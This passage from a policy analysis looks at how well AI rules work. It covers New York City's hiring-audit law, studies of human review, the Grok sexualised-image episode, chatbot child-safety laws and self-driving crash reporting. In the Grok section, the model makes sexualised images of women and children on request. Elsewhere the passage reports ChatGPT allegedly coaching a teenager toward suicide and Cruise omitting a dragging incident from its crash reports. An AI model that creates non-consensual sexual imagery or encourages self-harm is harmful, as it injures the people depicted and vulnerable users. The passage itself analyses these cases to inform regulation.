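Casper and colleagues argue persuasively that ignorance is a poor reason to reject a reporting duty, but they are less convincing about how much such duties will reveal. Gujarat had required audits for more than a decade, and the reports were badly wrong until someone began rechecking them. The claim that process rules cost little also rests mostly on argument, not measurement, although they note that the largest developers had already promised to take several of the listed steps. Good records may come too late to prevent an irreversible harm, so a government that takes such a risk seriously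 has to base some substantive limits on forecasts and breakeven estimates.

### Reporting duties and review dates

A law can reduce this conflict by taking effect in stages. If companies have to report injuries for a year or two before they have to add safeguards, the jump in reports happens before the safeguards begin, and the regulator has a baseline to compare against. The EU has delayed its high-risk duties to December 2027 and could use the time to collect figures on hiring and credit decisions now. A staged start would not suit a severe harm for which a cheap safeguard already exists, because people would suffer the harm during the wait.

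The law can also set a review date and state in advance which harm the review will measure, what the comparison will be, and what result would lead legislators to tighten, relax or repeal the rule. This makes it harder for the rule's supporters or opponents to pick a favourable figure later. The OECD calls any new rule an experiment, but finds that governments are still worse at reviewing rules afterwards than at assessing them beforehand.

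The review date should depend on how often the harm occurs. Wrong rejections by hiring software number in the thousands, so a two-year review could work if the regulator samples them. For accidents that happen four times a year, five years is closer to the minimum. A review of epidemic safeguards can only examine intermediate steps, such as whether testers still get past them. Legislators also have to choose what happens if nobody carries out the review. Automatic expiry presses a rule's supporters to produce evidence, but it also gives companies a reason to delay until the rule lapses and revives the uncertainty that discourages investment. For rare and severe harms, it is safer to keep the rule in force until a review gives a reason to change it.

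## Results from bias audits and required human review

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, and its law has now been in force for more than three years. Other laws rely on a person to check the software's decisions, and researchers have tested how well people do this. The results for both are mostly discouraging, but they suggest how to write better rules.

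### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, classify or recommend people for a job or promotion. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool will assess. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

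The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

The city's rules limit the law to cases where an employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law does not cover an employer that gives the software's score and an interview equal weight.

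The auditor's main task is to calculate the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might be breaking anti-discrimination law.

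For tools that give scores, the auditor counts the people who score above the median instead of those selected, which can hide a large gap. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The ratio of women's rate to men's is then 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of those are men, women's chance of an interview is a third of men's.

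The ratio doesn't measure accuracy either. Software that rejected people at random would have a ratio close to 1 but still turn away many good applicants. The audit only has to cover sex, race and ethnicity, so it can miss discrimination by age or disability.

### 18 audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as a job seeker would, a few months after the law took effect. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

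About 5% of the employers had therefore posted an audit, but this is not a compliance rate. An employer without an audit may be breaking the law, but it may also use no such software, have decided that its software isn't covered, or still be looking for an auditor. Some may have posted the audit where the students didn't find it. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies and don't have to tell anyone what they decided. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They also emailed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

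Many of those 23 may have been right. Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives the example of a company that uses AI to analyse a candidate's voice and body language alongside a couple of equally important factors. That company is exempt, and if the hiring manager pays most attention to the AI, it is hard to see how anyone would find out.

There is some evidence that employers keep bad results private. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors profit when people believe that tools need auditing, but the employers with the worst results do have the most reason to hide them. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a published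 ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a discrimination case that costs the employer far more.

The law did change some employers' behaviour. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* also reported that some employers had given up the tools, even without enforcement. Whether applicants benefited depends on how fairly recruiters judge them without the software, and the law doesn't require audits of recruiters.

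### What the published audits left out

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every bias audit report they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs.

| What the researchers found | Share |
|---|---|
| Race or sex unknown for some applicants | 83% of audits |
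| No date on which the employer first used the tool, though the law requires it | 86% of audits |
| No indication of which jobs the tool was used for | 62% of audits |
| Test data instead of records of real applicants | 16% of reports |
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% of audits |

Missing data on race or sex can greatly change an audit's result. In the earlier example, suppose another 25 applicants did not state their sex. If all 25 were women and the tool rejected them all, it advanced 40 of 125 women, and the ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.64. If it advanced them all, the ratio rises to 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that the true value could be below 0.8 for 70% of the impact ratios. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the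 same mix of groups as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

Some audits used test data in which a random number generator produced the applicants' scores, so the results had no clear connection to how the tool treats real people. Audits that use records of real applicants may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and a reader usually can't tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit. This matters because one employer might interview everyone who scores above 50 and another only those above 90, with very different effects on the same groups.

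A low ratio isn't proof of bias either, especially in a small group. In the city's worked example, a tool advances 7 of 17 Native American women, giving them a ratio of 0.79. If it had advanced one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some misleading figures, but it often leaves Native American and Pacific Islander applicants with no information.

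The researchers found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although an employer that still uses a tool needs a new audit every year.

### One problem or seventeen

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

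All 32 companies had already published an audit. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt explain that the names came from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a firm that carries out these audits. The counts of 1 and 17 therefore both exclude employers that published nothing, and these may well include the worst offenders.

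Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reported that the department had received two complaints in two years. So few complaints are very weak evidence of compliance, because an applicant who was never told about the software has no reason to complain. Applicants who did try to complain might not have got through, since three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. One caller was advised to complain to the employer accused of the violation.

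Lack of expertise explains part of this. The commissioner at the time told the city council that her department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). After the review, the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised better handling of complaints and more help from the city's technology office, but declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It also said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had little basis for judging this because it had checked only employers with published audits.

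Enforcement may now become stricter. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in 2026, and the mayor has given it more money and staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. A council bill from May would add an AI oversight office to the department. So far these are changes in staff and plans, and no fine for a missing bias audit has been widely reported.

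No study has measured whether Local Law 144 changed discrimination in hiring, and Wright and colleagues think it is impossible to tell from the published information. Researchers could have measured it by sending employers matched applications that differ only in the name, before and after July 2023, in New York and in a similar city. It is too late to collect that baseline, but researchers could still collect one in Connecticut before a law on hiring tools takes effect there in October 2027.

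### Requiring a person to check

The GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. Where it allows such decisions, the person affected can usually demand that a human intervene. The AI Act's delayed high-risk duties go further and will require developers to design systems that a person can understand and override. Deployers will have to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

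The main difficulty with human review is overreliance, which means accepting a machine's advice when it is wrong. One cause is that the software is usually right, so checking seldom seems worth the effort. Disagreeing can also take more work than agreeing, because the reviewer may have to explain why. Reviewers also tend to see the recommendation before forming their own view.

The recruiter in the first example caught 200 of 300 wrong rejections. If she had accepted nine in ten of those wrong rejections, she would have caught only 30, and the employer could still have reported that a person reviewed every rejection.

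In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can defend a doubtful algorithm by pointing to the person overseeing it, then blame that person when something goes wrong. Green proposed that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should justify using one at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both to public review.

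Green's first claim is easier to test than his second, which concerns how institutions behave. But Local Law 144 gives employers the kind of incentive he describes. A company can avoid the audit by saying its recruiters give other factors equal weight, even if they don't.

### Two experiments on hiring

Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested human review directly in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They asked 528 people to screen equally qualified applicants from different racial groups for 16 occupations, with help from a simulated AI whose racial preferences the researchers controlled. Without AI, or with an AI that had no preference, participants chose each group at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants did too, up to 90% of the time. Some followed it even though they thought its recommendations were poor.

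Participants who had shown no racial preference of their own reproduced most of the software's bias. But they were screening candidates for an experiment, and a recruiter who has to work with the person hired might be more careful.

In *The impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul and colleagues gave hiring and lending decisions to 1,400 professionals in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Some received advice from an AI that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Choices made with the fair AI were less biased by gender, though participants' own prejudices still had an effect. In this experiment, correcting the AI reduced discrimination more than having professionals check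 it.

Both experiments concern whether the guardrail works when someone uses it. Neither measures what happens after a law makes review compulsory.

### When review works

Defenders of human review can reply that these reviewers had little chance of detecting the software's bias. When two candidates are equally qualified, choosing either is reasonable, so the bias shows only in the pattern across hundreds of decisions, which a person looking at a few of them can't see.

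Reviewers do better when they have information that the software lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a computer's risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Staff had also spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records. A technical fault made the system show wrong scores for some families, and staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The study is retrospective and covers one office with trained staff, but it examines real decisions.

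*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people in which measures such as making participants decide before they saw the AI's advice reduced overreliance more than simply explaining the advice did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so an employer that let its staff choose the design might end up with a less effective one.

Review therefore has a reasonable chance of catching individual mistakes if the reviewer has independent information, enough time, and the authority to disagree without being penalised. Time is the easiest of these to check. Rereading 9,000 rejections a year at five minutes each takes 750 hours, or roughly 40% of a full-time job. If an employer reports that one person did it in 50 hours, that reviewer spent an average of 20 seconds on each. Planting known mistakes among the cases would give Green the evidence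 he asks for, at little cost.

Even with good reviewers, an audit would be necessary because it can detect patterns they miss. The equal-weight exemption in New York's rules treats human involvement as a reason not to audit, which is hard to justify on this evidence.

### Coverage, inspection and a duty to act

Wright and colleagues would require audits of any tool that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the result. This would include some tools that hardly affect decisions, but employers could no longer avoid an audit by describing their hiring process differently. A less demanding step would be to make every large employer state each year whether it uses such a tool and, if it considers the tool exempt, why. Inspectors could then check an employer's explanation for a missing audit.

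Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the regulator before they use a tool, and that the regulator publish all audits in one place. Inspectors would also have to visit employers that have not registered an audit. Choosing some of them at random, as California does for workplace safety, would give the city its first real estimate of how many employers break the law.

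Someone also has to act on a bad audit result. Since January 2026, it has been a civil rights violation in Illinois to use AI in employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory, whether or not anyone has audited the tool. A rejected applicant may still need an audit to prove her case. Connecticut relies mainly on telling applicants about the tool, though courts there may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when someone sues. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, describe both laws and note that Illinois has postponed its detailed rules on notice.

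Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. A strict minimum of 0.8 would penalise some employers for chance results in small groups, like the 17 women in the city's example. It would be fairer to give employers whose ratio falls below 0.8 a fixed time to collect more data, justify the difference, correct the tool or stop using it.

Employers would still have a reason to hide bad audits if publishing one exposed them to lawsuits. Legislators could offer some legal protection to an employer that publishes a poor result and fixes the cause by the deadline. The protection should not cover claims by people the tool has already rejected, or they would lose the evidence they need. Employers would therefore still have some reason to hide bad results, so the regulator would still need to inspect.

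## Results from rules on chatbots and sexual images

New York's hiring law took effect before anyone had collected baseline data. Sexual images made with AI are a better-documented case, because AI Forensics, a European non-profit, had already sampled images from the chatbot Grok when the social network X restricted it in January 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns X. Laws on how chatbots treat children are newer, and there is much less to measure so far.

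### Grok before and after the limits

Anyone could reply to a photo on X and ask Grok's public account for an altered version, which then appeared publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok made more than 4.4 million images of all kinds from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

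The best-known estimate, about three million sexualised images in 11 days, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Its researchers sampled 20,000 images at random and classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. They then applied that share to an estimated total of 4.6 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. They used the same method to estimate that there were more than 23,000 sexualised images of children, based on 101 in the sample. Even if the researchers classified every image correctly, the actual number of these could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 because of sampling error alone.

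The figure of three million depends more on the definition used than on chance. The Center counted people in underwear or swimwear as well as people in sexual positions, so the total includes images of very different severity. Some of the people shown may also have consented. Conger and colleagues counted only sexualised images of women and reached a more cautious estimate of 1.8 million.

X responded on 9 January by limiting image generation on the platform to paying users. On 14 January, it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user. Both dates are from Gilmour (2026), *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*.

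AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% of about 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, before the first limit, showed people in minimal attire. About 81% of those people appeared to be women. The share of images showing minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). The number of such images probably fell by more than the share, because the first limit also cut the total that Grok produced.

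It is hard to tell which change caused the fall. X announced the second limit only as AI Forensics was taking its second sample, so that announcement can't explain most of the fall. Charging for the feature would reduce the number of images, but it wouldn't obviously make the remaining ones less sexual. X may have tightened its filters before announcing it, or the craze may already have been fading. There was no similar service without the limits to compare it with. Still, a fall this large within two weeks is reasonably good evidence that safeguards worked on the public account.

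Grok still produced some sexualised images. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined 50,041 public conversations from 19 February to 27 March in which Grok produced an image. In about 3% of them, Grok supplied a sexualised image of someone at a user's request. This figure isn't comparable with the 10%, because it counts successful requests instead of everyone in minimal attire. The cases recurred throughout the five weeks. Many involved small edits, such as opening a few buttons or making a dress transparent, which a filter for words like "undress" would miss.

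Of the 839 users behind these cases, 170 were responsible for more than one, and those 170 accounted for 56% of the cases. If X had suspended each of them after their first case, it would have prevented about 45% of the cases in the sample, provided they didn't come back under new names.

The limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website, which AI Forensics found could still produce full nudity and sexual acts. Nine Reuters reporters tested the chatbot with photos of themselves and one another, often saying that the person had not consented. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The difference between the two rounds could be due to chance. Competing chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time, so a safeguard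 was feasible.

Blocking new images also did not remove the old ones. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still public on X, at least a week after Grok had made them.

### Did British law make X act?

Since March 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act had required X to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering intimate image abuse. The flood of images came nine months later, so these duties alone did not lead X to put effective safeguards in place beforehand.

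Enforcement, or the threat of it, may have done more. Ofcom, the regulator, contacted X on 5 January, and the first limit followed four days later. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and the second limit followed two days later. But India, Malaysia and the United States had also started investigations, and there was a public outcry, so nobody can separate Ofcom's influence from the rest. X changed its product before any regulator had found that it broke the law.

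The Act also did not fully cover the standalone Grok service, where the worst images remained. In February Ofcom (2026) explained that a chatbot falls outside the Act entirely if it lets people interact only with the chatbot, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. When a chatbot does fall within the Act, the images it makes without searching the internet are generally covered only if they are pornographic or users can share them with one another on the service. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, such as sexual images of women who had not consented. It could examine whether xAI checked users' ages before showing them pornography.

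The investigation into X continues. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, reports that accounts without proof of age could in some circumstances open pornography behind X's age gate. X fixed the fault immediately when Ofcom raised it. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, but its repair is a clearer example of a regulator getting a safeguard fixed than the January limits.

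Ofcom then set aside the duties specific to children to focus on illegal content. It had reached no findings by the time of that update, and it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

### New bans on the tools

Parliament has since moved to close part of the gap with the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026. The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* lists a new offence of making, adapting or supplying "nudification" tools, which generate fake intimate images of a person. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reports that platforms must also remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of notification and prevent re-uploads, and that the law is set to bring AI chatbots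 under the rules on illegal content. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) adds that individuals can be criminally liable for failing to comply with the takedown duty.

The 48-hour takedown deadline starts only when someone reports the image. A woman who doesn't know a picture of her exists can't report it, so the takedown rule mainly limits how far known images spread. The offence of supplying the tools applies earlier, making the images harder to create.

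The EU's ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The wording quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) covers realistic material showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or sexually explicit activities without explicit consent. The ban also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Providers must include adequate technical safeguards against creating such material, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). Fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies to general-purpose products as well as specialist nudification apps, so it covers a chatbot's own app and website, which Britain's 2023 Act largely did not.

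The ban is narrower than it sounds in another way. Much of what Grok produced in January showed people in bikinis or underwear, and on a plain reading, a picture of someone in a bikini doesn't show intimate parts. X's rule of 14 January is stricter on this point than the EU's law.

Enforcement may also be uneven. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament were concerned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban.

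AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, worried in April that a ban could go too far, especially for open-source AI. It argued that developers who take reasonable precautions should not be liable when someone else misuses their system or bypasses its safeguards. Requiring adequate rather than perfect safeguards partly addresses this concern. But users who download an open model can often remove its safeguards, so regulators will have to decide whether easily removed safeguards are adequate.

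The ban has applied for only three days, so there are no results yet. The closest evidence comes from the United States, where the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in April 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them when notified. Within a week of the House vote, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such material, announced that it was closing because a service provider had dropped it.

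*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined whether deepfake activity moved to three other forums. It used activity in each forum's sections for other kinds of pornography to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without the two events. Posts and requests for deepfakes rose above that estimate, and the increase lasted.

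The study can't separate the law's effect from that of MrDeepfakes closing, and the rise on one forum began before either. It also can't show whether the total rose or fell, because the increases elsewhere may have been smaller than what disappeared with the site. The data end in September 2025, only four months after the act became law. But the researchers found no sign that the three forums were taking material down, and people who expect no enforcement have little reason to stop.

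### What the chatbot laws require

Other laws regulate conversations with companion chatbots, which are AI systems that simulate a continuing relationship with the user. Common Sense Media found in a 2025 survey that 72% of US teenagers aged 13 to 17 had tried one. California and New York have passed the most detailed rules.

California's SB 243 has been in effect since January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes the law's duties, which include directing users at risk of suicide to helplines. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

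Governor Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119, in September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. Companies can be liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output, according to *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, helped to shape the law and supported it. Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the law's duties because it doesn't allow users under 18. Under that exemption, teenagers' protection depends on how well the company can keep them from using its chatbot.

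New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It lists 12 kinds of behaviour that chatbots may not direct at minors, and it covers general-purpose assistants as well as products sold as companions, according to *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026).

| Duty | Where | Main harm it targets | How it should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent suicidal content and offer crisis support | Both California laws | Suicide and self-harm | Withholds encouragement and brings in human help |
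| Tell users they are talking to AI | SB 243 | Deception | Reminds them that no person is listening |
| Suggest a break every three hours | SB 243, for known minors | Overuse | Interrupts long sessions |
| Limit sexual content | All three, chiefly for minors | Sexual harm to children | Blocks the output |
| Limit flattery and simulated relationships | Adam's Law and New York | Dependence and isolation | Makes the chatbot less like a friend |
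| No reuse of intimate details after 12 hours | New York, for minors | Dependence and manipulation | Stops the chatbot building on earlier confidences |
| Parental controls | Adam's Law | Several of these | Lets parents restrict use |
| Report incidents | Adam's Law | Any of these | Reveals failures that companies can fix |

Several duties in SB 243 apply only if the company knows that a user is a minor, which gives it a reason not to find out. New York largely removes that incentive by letting companies offer the restricted features only after they use an approved method to establish that the user is an adult.

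### From better replies to less harm

Researchers can measure a chatbot's replies fairly easily. They could pose as a distressed 14-year-old, hold the same long conversations before and after a law takes effect, and count how often the chatbot encourages self-harm or offers a helpline. Better results would show that its behaviour had improved, but not that fewer teenagers were hurt.

In an invented example, 1,000 users are in crisis, and a law raises the share to whom a chatbot offers a helpline from 40% to 80%. If one in ten of the additional 400 users contacts the helpline, and a quarter of those 40 contacts make a real difference, the law helps ten people. The chatbot's score has doubled, while the outcome has improved for 1% of the users in crisis. That may easily justify requiring the chatbot to show a phone number, but someone who saw only the test score would expect a much larger effect.

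From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made. These figures will have a similar limitation, because more referrals could mean better detection, more users in distress or more false alarms. An outside auditor could check a sample of conversations for missed cases, but legislators removed a requirement for third-party audits from the bill before passing it. The law requires companies to use "evidence-based methods" to detect suicidal thoughts but doesn't specify what qualifies.

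Some safeguards could also do harm. A chatbot that ended the conversation whenever someone mentioned suicide would never encourage it, but might leave that person with nobody to talk to. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a Stanford study in which 3% of young adults who used a companion chatbot said it had temporarily halted their suicidal thoughts. This self-reported benefit is weak evidence, but it is a reason to test for harm from refusals as well as from bad advice. Detecting a crisis also means analysing private conversations, and some users may say less if they know that.

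A company could learn more by randomly assigning users to different designs. It could compare two ways of offering crisis support, since withholding support from a control group would be wrong, and later ask users, with their consent, whether they contacted anyone. Break reminders are easier to test because leaving them out is unlikely to endanger anybody.

### The dispute over age checks

Ambrose (2026), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that much of this legislation copies ineffective rules from social media. Ambrose says that age checks for everyone inconvenience adults and force companies to collect more personal data, while bans and broad content limits cut children off from useful tools. Newsom raised a similar objection in 2025 when he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter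 bill, because it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on companion chatbots for minors.

New York's rule on flattery shows how a content limit can overreach. An earlier draft covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety. The final text drops that condition and doesn't define flattery, so a chatbot that tells a pupil "that's a smart question" might break the law. A cautious company could remove ordinary encouragement from a homework tutor in response.

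Age checks also make mistakes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a chatbot has nine million adult users and one million minors, and its check misjudges 5% of each group. It would let 50,000 minors through and wrongly restrict 450,000 adults, who would have to show identification or accept the restrictions. Some of the minors it correctly identified would move to other products. The study by Brown and colleagues found that only about a tenth of the browsing time on the top pornography sites stopped after US states required age checks.

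Supporters of these laws point to young people who have formed intense relationships with chatbots and to alleged advice on self-harm. They can also argue that a rule can be worthwhile without stopping every child. Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, took roughly this position in October when he gave evidence to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2026). He called effective age assurance vital but said "it ain't going to solve everything", and he wanted to publish measures of what children experience.

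Cheshire said that more than 80% of British 11- to 16-year-olds use social media, despite a minimum age of 13. If the year groups are equal in size, 13- to 16-year-olds make up about 67% of that age range. Even if all of them use social media, at least 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds must use it too. A stated minimum age has clearly not kept those children out, but the figure is little evidence of how well checks that require proof of age would work.

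Enforcement can get sites to adopt age checks. In September, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, and the site introduced the checks. The case does not show whether fewer children see pornography as a result.

Ambrose's main alternative is a child flag. Parents would flag a device as a child's when they set it up, and apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child. This would collect less data and leave most adults alone. But it works only if a parent sets the flag, and the children at greatest risk may be those whose parents are least involved. It would also need a law requiring device makers and apps to take part, so the disagreement is partly about which guardrail to require. Ambrose also supports rules on how chatbots respond to children with suicidal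 thoughts.

Legislators could resolve much of the dispute by separating the duties. No adult needs a chatbot that encourages suicide, so companies can block such encouragement and offer crisis support for everyone without asking users' ages. Age matters for sexual role-play and simulated relationships, which adults may legitimately want. The case for an age check is much stronger for those features than for a chatbot's praise of homework.

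New York's law will allow a useful comparison from January if companies change their products only there. Researchers could survey teenagers in New York and in a similar state about which chatbots they use, how long they spend on them and whether they have sought help from a person. They would need to run the first survey before 1 January to have a baseline.

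## Results from self-driving cars and medical devices

Road injuries are better documented than harm from chatbot conversations, because police and insurers log crashes and governments estimate how many miles people drive. Safety law also already covers both cars and medical devices. If rules on AI reduce harm, these two fields are among the most likely places to see it. But so far, researchers have measured the safety of one company's cars much better than they have measured how any rule affects that safety.

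### What companies must report after a crash

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), acts afterwards through investigations and recalls. Since 2021 it has also ordered named companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The current order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It applies if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

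| What happened | Systems covered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Self-driving and driver assistance | Five days |
| A vehicle needed towing | Self-driving only | Five days |
| Damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Self-driving only | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | Self-driving only | 15th of the next month |

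A company that reports late or untruthfully faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a cap of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Earlier versions of the order required companies to report almost any contact. A company no longer has to report a scrape that is cheap to repair if another vehicle ran into its car, so a drop in reports after June 2025 doesn't mean that crashes fell. NHTSA decided in May 2026 to keep the current version and plans to make it a permanent rule. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA estimates the reporting burden at 19,208 hours a year and declines to require reports of near misses because they would add to it. The agency calls the order an early-warning mechanism for defects.

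The order also misses harm that involves no collision. For example, a patient could die because a robotaxi blocked an ambulance. NHTSA's head told companies in July that they must quickly fix a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A week later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. A planned rule in the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda would start with a request for public input on how to test such behaviour.

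### California's permits and the Cruise crash

California goes further and requires companies to get permission before they test or deploy self-driving cars. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public deployment. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission. The DMV can suspend a permit if the cars are unsafe or if the company misrepresents safety information.

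In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision and started a pull-over manoeuvre, which dragged her about 20 feet. The manoeuvre was a safeguard meant to get the car out of traffic after a crash.

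The department said Cruise had at first shown it video only up to the initial stop. Cruise disputed this. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had tried to play the whole video to officials over a poor connection, but had not told them about the dragging. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash, and Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide. It later paid $1.5 million under a settlement with NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

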